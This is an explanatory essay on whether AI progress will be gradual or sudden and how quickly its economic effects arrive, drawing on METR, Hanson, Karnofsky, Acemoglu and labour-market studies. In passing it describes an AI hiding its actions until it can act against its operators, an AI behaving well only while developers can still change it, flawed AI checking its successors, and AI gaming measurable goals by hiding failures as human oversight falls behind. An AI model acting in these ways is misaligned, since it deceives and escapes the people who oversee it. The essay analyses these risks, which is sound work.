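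A gradual change in the growth rate is just as hard to rule out, and its effect increases with the length of the forecast. The next table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 131 days and each later one takes slightly more or less time than the one before.

| Each doubling compared with the last | 10% shorter | The same | 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 7 doublings | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
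| Time for 20 doublings | 3.2 years | 7.2 years | 20.5 years |

The seven-doublings example is reasonably reliable, but a forecast of 20 doublings depends mostly on a guess about how the rate will change. METR noted in January 2026 that changing this assumption alone could move the date when the AI Futures Project's model predicts an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

**A trend may slow because something it depends on can't keep growing.** In early 2026 the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months (about 110 days), a little longer than the 89 days it had measured for models since 2024. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks changed between the two measurements, and the new rate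 is still very fast.

**People may stop wanting more.** Airliner speed is the standard example of a trend that stopped. In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic at under 120 miles an hour, and by the late 1950s passenger jets cruised at almost 600. Speed had grown about 4% a year for 40 years. If that growth had continued, airliners would now fly at about 9,000 miles an hour, but most still fly at about the same speed as the first jets. Concorde flew more than twice as fast from 1976 to 2003, so faster airliners were physically possible. But it burned far more fuel per passenger, its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land, and few people would pay the fares.

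Each doubling of aircraft speed was also worth less than the last. Doubling the speed of a seven-hour flight saves three and a half hours, and doubling it again saves less than two, while the trip to the airport takes just as long. Demand for better AI shows no sign of falling in this way, but a trend's past record gives little indication of when further improvements will stop being worth their cost.

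### Can new methods keep a trend going?

The usual reply to these objections is that a trend can outlast any one method. Computers moved from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. Each method had limits, but the cost of calculation kept falling because a better method was ready in time.

Suppose each new method for building AI improves it tenfold over five years and then stalls. If the next method always arrives just as the last one stalls, AI improves 10,000-fold in 20 years. If the next method always arrives five years late, AI improves 100-fold in that time. The delays halve the average growth rate, but the trend continues. It ends only if no new method arrives, as has happened so far with airliners, where nothing affordable has replaced the subsonic jet.

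David Roodman, who modelled long-run economic growth for the funder Open Philanthropy, accepts that improving computer chips at the usual pace is getting more expensive. He notes that past economic slowdowns ended with bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, but says no one can be sure the same will happen this time. World output took about 600 years to double before 1570, so a very long time can pass before the next burst.

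Unlike these examples, AI can help find its own next method. It is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so the wait between methods could get shorter. This is a reason to expect growth to continue for some time, but it doesn't guarantee that another method exists.

### Do effects keep up with capability?

Even if AI keeps improving, the gains may be worth less and less. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day. An AI that does it in an hour makes the design 24 times faster but hardly affects when anyone gets vaccinated, because testing, approval and manufacturing take nearly all the time.

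How much this matters depends on how value grows with capability. If value grows with the square root of capability, exponential progress still produces exponential growth in value, at half the rate. But if value grows with the logarithm of capability, each doubling of capability adds the same amount of value, so exponential progress produces only linear growth. The difference is as large as that between the third and fourth rows of the time-horizon table.

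Later improvements can also be worth more than earlier ones, even if they automate fewer tasks. Suppose each improvement lets AI do half of the research tasks that people still have to do. The first takes over 50% of the original work, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. If the remaining human work limits the pace of research, each halving of that work doubles the maximum speed, so each improvement adds more speed than the one before.

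The last weakness in the argument is that other forces can offset growth. Population growth did this for longer than any other force in history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes how better ways of producing food and goods mostly led to more people, who went on living near subsistence. Hanson estimates that world output grew almost 200-fold during the farming era, but the average farmer did not become rich over those thousands of years.

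Some effects of AI could also be offset. A company may gain no advantage from a better AI if its competitors have one too, and better tools for defending software may cancel out better tools for attacking it. But offsetting one effect doesn't necessarily offset the others. Population growth held down living standards, but it also covered much of the planet with farms. AI could likewise leave the balance between companies unchanged while greatly changing what they all do.

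The argument from persistence is therefore best treated as conditional. It is a good reason to reject the idea that slow progress must have small effects, and its first premise has held for AI so far. But it can't establish that any particular effect will grow without limit.

### Does gradual progress bring effects earlier?

Christiano thinks a gradual takeoff would change the world sooner than a sudden one. In *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that people who expect a gradual takeoff and people who expect a sudden one disagree mainly about the period before superintelligent AI exists. Those who expect a sudden takeoff think weaker systems will matter little and economic growth will jump from 3% a year to 3,000%, with no period of 30% growth in between. Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to have almost as large an effect as the best one, so the world would already be changing radically when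 superintelligence arrives.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in year ten and has 1,000 times the effect of today's AI. If growth is sudden, the effect stays at today's level for ten years and then jumps to 1,000 times that level. If growth is gradual, the effect doubles every year, so it passes 10 times today's level in the fourth year and 100 times in the seventh, before the sudden jump would have happened.

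Yudkowsky objected that this comparison treats the date of superintelligence as fixed. If gradual progress means that each doubling takes three years instead of one, the effect reaches 10 only in year 10 and 1,000 in year 30. The large effects then come much later than in the sudden case, and are earlier only relative to superintelligence. He is right, and Christiano's claim holds only when comparing gradual and sudden paths to the same endpoint. Gradual progress can also make superintelligence arrive sooner, if weaker systems help build stronger ones.

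More fundamentally, Yudkowsky disputed that weaker systems would have large effects. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact, as with Bitcoin. Shortly before physicists built the first nuclear reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could, but it was useless as a source of power. DeepMind's first AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing laboratory methods.

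In his most worrying example, an AI wants to act against its operators. It has good reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, and good reason to act once it can hide everything. Its behaviour would therefore change all at once, even if its ability to hide improved smoothly.

Yudkowsky therefore expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until the sudden end of human civilisation, with no stage of 30% growth in between. So far, weaker systems have been more useful than he expected. If METR is right, AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic before it could do research by itself, which is the kind of early effect Christiano predicted. There has not yet been a comparable effect on world output. The usefulness of weaker systems also does not weaken the concealment example, because a long record of useful systems reveals little about what a system would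 do if it could hide completely.

### The Industrial Revolution was slow

The Industrial Revolution is the clearest historical case of modest growth with enormous effects. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong.

| Year the doubling ended | 1000 | 1570 | 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | 1960 | 1975 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
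| Years it took | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 15 | 20 |

World output grew by only about 0.7% a year in the century before 1860, which included the spread of steam power and the first railways. That rate is low by today's standards, but it was enough to roughly double output over the century. Output doubled three more times in the next hundred years, and by 1960 the world economy was about 16 times as large as in 1765.

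Until the 1970s, doubling times generally got shorter. Extending that acceleration gives extreme forecasts, such as Roodman's curve, which reaches infinity this century. But AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that growth over the last half-century has fallen well behind the long-run trend. The early figures are also very rough. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one contributor who had published such a model concedes that the data are too poor for sophisticated mathematics to add much to ordinary argument.

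### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson thought history looked more like a series of exponential curves than a single accelerating one. Each "growth mode" has a roughly constant doubling time until a much faster mode replaces it. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode is more than 100 times faster than the one before it.

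If another transition sped growth up by a similar factor, the economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson's later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, gives a more cautious version, in which the economy starts doubling every month or faster within a century or so, and the transition takes less than five years.

In the model, a revolution can build up unnoticed because a new mode of growth may exist on a small scale long before it affects total growth. Hanson suggests science as an example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double. Suppose a new sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and grows by 30% a year while everything else grows by 3%. The sector takes 20 years to reach a tenth of the economy, but less than ten more to reach half. By then the whole economy is growing by more than 16% a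 year.

Hanson points out that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the rest of the economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, a sector changes the economy so much that total growth speeds up to match it. Rapid growth in AI is what we would expect to see at the start of a new growth mode, but many ordinary industries also grew rapidly when they were small.

The model's forecasts have a mixed record. It put the midpoint of the shift to the 6.3-year mode in 2020, which implies growth of more than 5% a year by then, rising towards 11%. Actual growth has stayed near 3%. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. An alternative version of the model fits the past almost as well, but in that version the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. *A note on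 historical economic growth* describes Hanson's paper as the main attempt to explore whether a faster mode could follow. Because the model is based on so few past transitions, it is better evidence that growth rates can change enormously than of when they will change.

### Why 2% can't last forever

Today's growth rate feels normal because nobody alive remembers anything else. Holden Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that it must be temporary. At 2% a year, the economy doubles every 35 years. In 8,200 years it would double about 234 times and become roughly 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Nobody could get beyond our galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, and the galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

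Faster growth reaches the same limit sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for about 20. Karnofsky also cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

One objection is that value doesn't have to come from matter. People might keep finding better ways to use the same atoms, much as a good novel is worth more than blank paper. Karnofsky devoted a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, to this objection. In the original essay he allows that technology might one day support a whole civilisation per atom, but says that getting there would transform life far more than anything in history has. Growth could then continue at 2% only with changes far beyond business as usual.

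Another objection is that nobody needs to worry about a limit thousands of years away. Karnofsky replies in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that to an observer billions of years old, the present growth rate would seem to have only just begun. He concludes that we live in an unusual period, which could end in stagnation, explosive growth or collapse. The calculation doesn't show which of these will happen, or when. It rules out 2% growth forever, but not over the next century, when it would produce sevenfold growth and use up fewer than three of the 234 doublings.

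## Why economic effects lag behind capability

AI capabilities have grown faster since 2024, but world output still grows at about 3% a year. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". A capable model changes output only after companies build products on it, people start using them and organisations rearrange their work. Some of these steps take years no matter how good the model is. Economists disagree about whether the eventual effect will be modest, large or explosive.

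### From a capable model to changed output

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe four stages through which AI affects the economy. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Then individuals and companies adopt the products, and finally society adapts to them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't necessarily lead to faster adoption or adaptation.

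Adoption has been quick. Anthropic (2025) reports that 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, a level that the internet took about five years to reach. But many people use it only a little. In his slides based on the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts generative AI's share of American working hours at 0.5–3.5%, although 40% of adults used it. The essay estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies that people saved about a quarter of the time they spent on work with AI. Those figures describe 2024, and use has probably grown a lot since. Even so, saving a quarter of the time on 2% of working hours adds only half a percent to output.

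The next obstacle is that AI may speed up only part of a job. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so if AI did it instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish projects only one and a half times as fast. Larger gains require companies to change how they choose, check and maintain software.

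Low reliability also holds companies back, because someone has to check every case as long as any of them might fail. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points.

Some steps depend on things outside the company. Regulators may forbid a use, or a safety-critical system may be too hard to replace. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. New medicines must be tested in people. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (2026) announced that in September Insilico had begun the last major stage of testing for rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that it found with AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

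Slow trials delay the benefits of faster discovery, but they don't necessarily make them smaller. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. Instant discovery would shorten the total from 12 years to eight. If it also gave companies ten times as many good candidates, and hospitals could find enough patients to test them, ten times as many drugs would reach the market each year, but only after eight years of testing.

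### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In the late 1980s, companies spent heavily on computers, but measured productivity grew slowly. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. Both were "general purpose engines", useful in almost every industry but only after many other things had changed.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

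A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from them to each machine. Many owners began by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts, which saved some fuel. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this layout required new factories and engineers who knew how to design them, and few owners wanted to scrap an old factory that still made money.

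Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and the economist Paul David attributed around half of the increase to electric motors. Although the motors had improved steadily for decades, a forecaster who looked only at productivity in 1910 would have concluded that electricity hardly mattered.

David later defended the comparison against critics who thought that electrification and computerisation had little in common. AI differs from both in that it runs on computers and networks that most companies already own. Companies can adopt it without tearing down a building, so it may well spread faster than electric motors did. But they still have to change procedures, contracts and training, which can be as hard to replace as a factory.

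### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a company takes work that official statistics mostly don't count as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show how this at first makes a new technology look worse than it is, and later makes it look better than it is.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year. Ten of them spend three years redesigning the company around AI instead of making units.

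| Year | Before | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Units made | 100 | 90 | 115 | 130 |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 115 | 130 |

During the first three years, the workers produce 90 units and a redesign. The redesign is an asset, like a new machine, but it isn't included in the statistics, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. Afterwards, the redesign helps make the extra units, and the whole gain appears in the statistics as productivity growth because the asset was never counted. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

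These errors can be large across a whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be about 16% above the official figure if the hidden investment that went with computer hardware and software were counted.

The J-curve is less useful for predicting the future. Until the gains arrive or fail to, a company at the bottom of the curve looks the same in productivity figures as one that has wasted its money. Slow growth today is therefore consistent with a large effect later, but it isn't evidence that one is coming.

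### Acemoglu's small number

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect over the next ten years in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. The method uses a standard result in economics, which holds for fairly small changes:

gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy's tasks. Two experiments, one with writers and one with customer-support agents, suggested an average saving of 27% on labour. Labour is a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the saving on total cost is about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade.

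Acemoglu lowered this productivity estimate to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and score, and other tasks would probably gain less. Output would rise somewhat more than productivity, by roughly 1% in ten years, because companies would also invest in equipment.

All three inputs now look too low. The experiments used early language models. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where companies often had to pay for a system built for one purpose, but today's models can do many jobs without being custom-built for each. More tasks are probably exposed now too, since METR's time horizons have grown from minutes to about a working week. The next table applies the same formula to other, illustrative inputs.

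| Tasks exposed | Share of those profitable to automate | Saving on labour | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 11% |

AI can also save less time in real workplaces than in experiments. In METR's early 2025 trial, it slowed experienced programmers down.

Even in the last row, AI adds only about one percentage point a year to growth, which would be a big change by recent standards but nowhere near an explosion. Acemoglu's method adds up savings on tasks that people already do. Even with better inputs, it would leave out entirely new products, any effect of AI on the pace of scientific discovery, and any feedback in which a richer economy builds more AI.

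### Weak links

Estimating the effects of larger changes requires a theory of how tasks depend on one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats production as a chain of tasks that can't easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and tasks that are hard to automate come to make up most of the costs. Farming, for example, employed around 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% now, because food became cheaper and people didn't eat proportionally more.

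Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks that AI can do and half to tasks that only people can do. Suppose too that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, so neither kind replaces the other well, and that workers move freely to wherever they are most useful.

| Productivity in the automated tasks | 1 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
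| Share of spending on automated tasks | 50% | 33% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

However productive the automated half of tasks becomes, output can't more than quadruple. It doubles once because everybody moves to the tasks that still need people, and again because the automated tasks are no longer scarce. About three-quarters of that gain arrives with the first hundredfold improvement in the automated tasks. Those tasks then make up 9% of spending, and another hundredfold improvement raises output by less than a fifth.

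The limit is much tighter for a small part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, so by the same formula, an unlimited supply of it would raise total output by only about 2% if everyone else went on working as before.

Growth can continue if automation keeps spreading to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines' productivity within a task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automating a task therefore helps mainly because its productivity begins to grow at the machines' rate. If tasks that make up 10% of spending moved from people to machines, the overall annual growth rate would at first rise by about 0.3 percentage points. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past economic growth to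 automation.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will speed up greatly only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links. The gains would come late but could still be large. In the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in less than six years. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner and, mainly for that reason, expects growth of at least 30% a year by then.

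### If AI could do every job

The case for explosive growth starts from the same theory and removes the last human task. Davidson made it in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), where explosive means at least 30% a year. At present a richer economy can build more machines, but it can't quickly produce more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less. If AI could do everything that workers do, an economy could buy labour as easily as machines. Twice as many machines and AI workers would make twice as much, and the economy could reinvest the proceeds in still more of both. Growth would then be:

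growth rate = share of output reinvested × (output ÷ value of machines) − share of machines that wear out

The next table assumes that the economy reinvests a quarter of its output. "Machines" includes the computers that run AI workers.

| Yearly output per $1 of machines | Growth if 5% wear out each year | Growth if 20% wear out each year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3% | −12% |
| $1 | 20% | 5% |
| $2 | 45% | 30% |

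Full automation alone doesn't guarantee explosive economic growth. AI workers and robots must also be cheap compared with what they produce and last long enough to pay for their replacements. Davidson argues that AI workers would also do research. Their discoveries would raise output per dollar spent on machines, so growth would keep accelerating.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined nine objections to the idea that AI will cause explosive growth, including regulation, physical shortages and slow automation, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They judged explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI. Sarma and colleagues describe Epoch AI's later GATE model as joining forecasts of AI capability to a model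 of the economy. In GATE, the pace of automation depends on investment. More computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

The two sides mostly accept the same equations but disagree about whether some essential tasks will stay slow long after AI can do most of the others. If nothing can replace those tasks, they will limit growth even if they make up only a tenth of the economy. That limit disappears if AI and robots take them over within a few years of the rest.

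Past data can't settle this, because no economy has ever automated nearly everything. Tasks may also remain unautomated for reasons other than their difficulty for AI. Customers may insist on a human nurse, the law may require a human judge, and concrete takes time to set. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI complain that bold forecasts often rely only on AI's growing abilities, with little analysis of how hard the technology would be to build. The same complaint applies to forecasts of slow growth that are based on a bottleneck but don't include an estimate of how long it would take to remove.

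### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They still expect the effects to be large, since by "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that benefits and harms come from using AI rather than from inventing it, and that the main obstacles to using it are outside the laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor have largely kept their argument despite faster progress since 2025. In September 2025 they explained in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so they did not count a disappointing model as evidence for their view or an impressive one as evidence against it. By July 2026 Narayanan was describing the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that improves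 itself. He also accepted that today's AI could transform the economy once society has removed the obstacles, which might take a couple of decades. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and treat each bottleneck as something to work on. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, people should ask how to make trials faster.

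That answer is consistent, but it combines two claims of very different strength. Hardly anyone denies that AI has to be used before it affects the economy, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their central thesis almost tautological. The forecast that these effects will take decades needs more support, because it also relies on the pattern of past technologies and on the assumption that AI won't speed up its own adoption.

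AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the forecast, arguing that the boldest users set the pace of adoption rather than the most careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts, which adopt new software slowly. But one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Because people can talk to AI much as they would to an assistant, they can start using it without a purchasing committee or a training course.

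The reply also argues that a few users matter far more than the rest. AI companies, governments and armed forces could change the world before most businesses had reorganised. AI companies are skilled at using their own models and face little regulation, so the obstacles that delay adoption elsewhere hardly slow them. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic supports this. A sufficiently capable AI might also help to remove obstacles to adoption, by writing the software that connects it to old systems or by helping officials to process applications.

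The first of these arguments is the weakest, because widespread use can still be shallow. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan hasn't changed how many patients the hospital can treat. The argument about key users is much stronger, though it concerns power and risk more than national output. The last argument depends on how capable AI becomes. AI that only helps with paperwork would do little to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for a year.

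The two camps disagree less than the titles of their work suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if such systems arrived and came into use within a decade, the effects would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in their newsletter that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

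The statement also predicted that the world would probably still look much the same in early 2029, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science on its own. The prediction about discovery failed in mathematics within a year, but the one about jobs has held up so far. Williams (2026) draws a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, arguing that the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction.

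### Jobs in 2026

Early employment data give mixed evidence for these theories. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

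These findings are consistent, because a large cut in hiring reduces headcount only slowly. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 150 leave each year. If it cuts hiring by a fifth, it takes on 120 people instead of 150. Its headcount falls by only 3% in the first year, but people looking for their first job lose a fifth of their openings there.

AI may not be the cause, however. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a wider cause, such as a weak economy. If the Canadian pattern held elsewhere, a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate AI's effect. The American and French studies reduce this error by comparing exposed jobs with others,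 but their estimates would still include the effect of anything else that hit exposed jobs harder.

Call centres should show an effect early, because answering routine questions is among the things chatbots do best. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, estimates that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, a decline of about 2% a year. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association, cited in a 2026 Straits Times article, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*

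Cheaper work can also create more demand for the people who do it. Suppose AI lets each translator do twice as much and the price halves. If customers then order three times as much translation, the number of translators rises by half. If they order only one and a half times as much, it falls by a quarter. Narayanan points out that translator employment has stayed roughly stable even though AI translation came close to human quality almost ten years ago, and that the number of radiologists has grown despite a famous prediction that they would disappear.

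In those examples, AI did part of the job and people did the rest. Once AI does the whole job more cheaply, extra demand can't protect workers, because customers will order the extra work from AI. The record so far is therefore good evidence about partial automation but weak evidence about full automation. This is also why employment in a particular occupation could be stable before it changes rapidly.

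### A forecast from 2025

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" how faster AI research would affect the wider world. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. The sample was tiny, and METR called the results only suggestive.

The first question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. For the answer to be yes, effective compute had to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The second question concerned four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19.

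| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Progress triples in speed before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats people at month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of the four extreme events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about research once they assumed that AI could do month-long projects. They still disagreed widely about the effects on society, even when METR asked them to assume that progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. Assuming faster progress raised both groups' estimates by similar proportions, but the superforecasters' estimates started so low that they barely rose in absolute terms. Many superforecasters doubted that AI could overcome physical barriers and human intervention quickly enough.

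The forecasts can't be scored until 2029, but the first already looks too cautious. On benchmark indexes, Anthropic's recent pace is about three and a half times the industry's in 2023. The forecasters measured progress in effective compute, which index points don't convert to precisely, and the pace would have to last for two years to meet the forecast. Still, one company came close to a threefold acceleration within about a year of the survey, before AI could reliably do month-long projects.

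None of the forecasts about society has had a fair test yet. But the experts generally took a threefold acceleration in research to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to cause massive changes in energy use. If Anthropic's pace is near that level, research can accelerate this much while people still do most of the world's work. That would weaken the experts' reason for expecting faster research to bring upheaval, though it is little evidence about what would happen if AGI did arrive.

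## How slow change can still cause lasting harm

If AI's effects take decades to arrive, people have more time to notice problems and fix them. This is the main reason to think gradual progress is safer. It is a good reason, but it assumes that people will recognise the problems while they are still small and that their fixes will keep up with them.

### The case for gradual progress

Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) considers an AI that behaves well only while its developers can still change it. Developers could try to ensure that no AI ever lies about its intentions, or they could deal with bad systems as they appear. They have to get an AI's values right the first time if it might suddenly become far more capable than everything around it, but with continuous progress, each AI is only slightly better than its predecessors, including those that help to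 monitor it. Barnett expected a failure to look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's, than a sudden takeover.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun makes a similar argument, pointing out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a security breach but not from extinction. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what the two men said in separate podcast interviews. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from the failures.

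Smaller steps also mean more steps. Suppose developers use each AI to check the next one, and each check has a 2% chance of missing a serious flaw. Over 50 generations, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. That is higher than the risk from a single jump with a 50% chance of a missed flaw. Gradual progress can still be safer if later checks catch what earlier ones missed, but they may not if the flawed AI is doing the checking.

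### When safeguards fall behind

Safeguards can improve every year and still become less adequate. Suppose AI writes changes to a company's software and people review them. The number of changes grows by 30% a year, while better tools let the reviewers check 20% more each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that need checking | 1 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 13.8 | 190 |
| Changes that reviewers can check | 1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |
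| Ratio | 1 | 1.08 | 1.49 | 2.23 | 4.96 |

If the number of changes a company makes grows 30% a year and the number it reviews grows 20%, a company that starts by reviewing every change will have a ratio of changes to reviews of (1.3 ÷ 1.2)ᵗ after t years. It will review 92% of changes after one year and 45% after ten. Its managers could then truthfully report that they review about six times as many changes as they did at the start, even though the share they review has fallen by more than half.

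Spare capacity hides the problem for longer. If the reviewers could have checked twice as many changes at the start, they would keep up for more than eight years. The company would have a perfect record throughout that time, and nobody could tell from it that the reviewers were about to fall behind.

Slower growth delays this but doesn't necessarily prevent it. If the growth rates of changes and reviewing capacity both halve, to 15% and 10% a year, the ratio of changes to capacity takes almost 16 years to double instead of just under nine. But if the number of changes grows by only 15% a year while reviewing capacity still grows by 20%, the ratio falls. A slowdown in AI therefore makes people safer only if safeguards don't slow down as much.

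In practice the rates aren't fixed, because a company can respond to an accident by hiring more reviewers. The argument that people learn from small failures relies on this kind of response. Somebody has to notice the failure, trace it to its cause and consider it serious enough to spend money on.

### "What failure looks like"

Christiano expected a gradual takeoff, but in *What failure looks like* (2019) he describes two ways it could end badly, which he calls going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

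The gradual harm begins with the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how many it has prevented. Machine learning is very good at pursuing measurable goals because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that raise the score. An AI told to reduce complaints about the police might therefore learn to suppress complaints or hide failures.

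At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to get harder as the systems become too complex for people to correct without AI, which would itself pursue measurable goals. People would gradually lose the ability to steer society, even as they got richer.

He thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. AI-driven manipulation might look much like ordinary corporate lobbying, and any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Each step might also be reasonable on its own. Suppose each new use of AI brings an obvious benefit but reduces people's remaining influence over decisions by 1%. After 100 such steps, they would have 37% of their influence left, and they might have refused to give up that much influence all at once.

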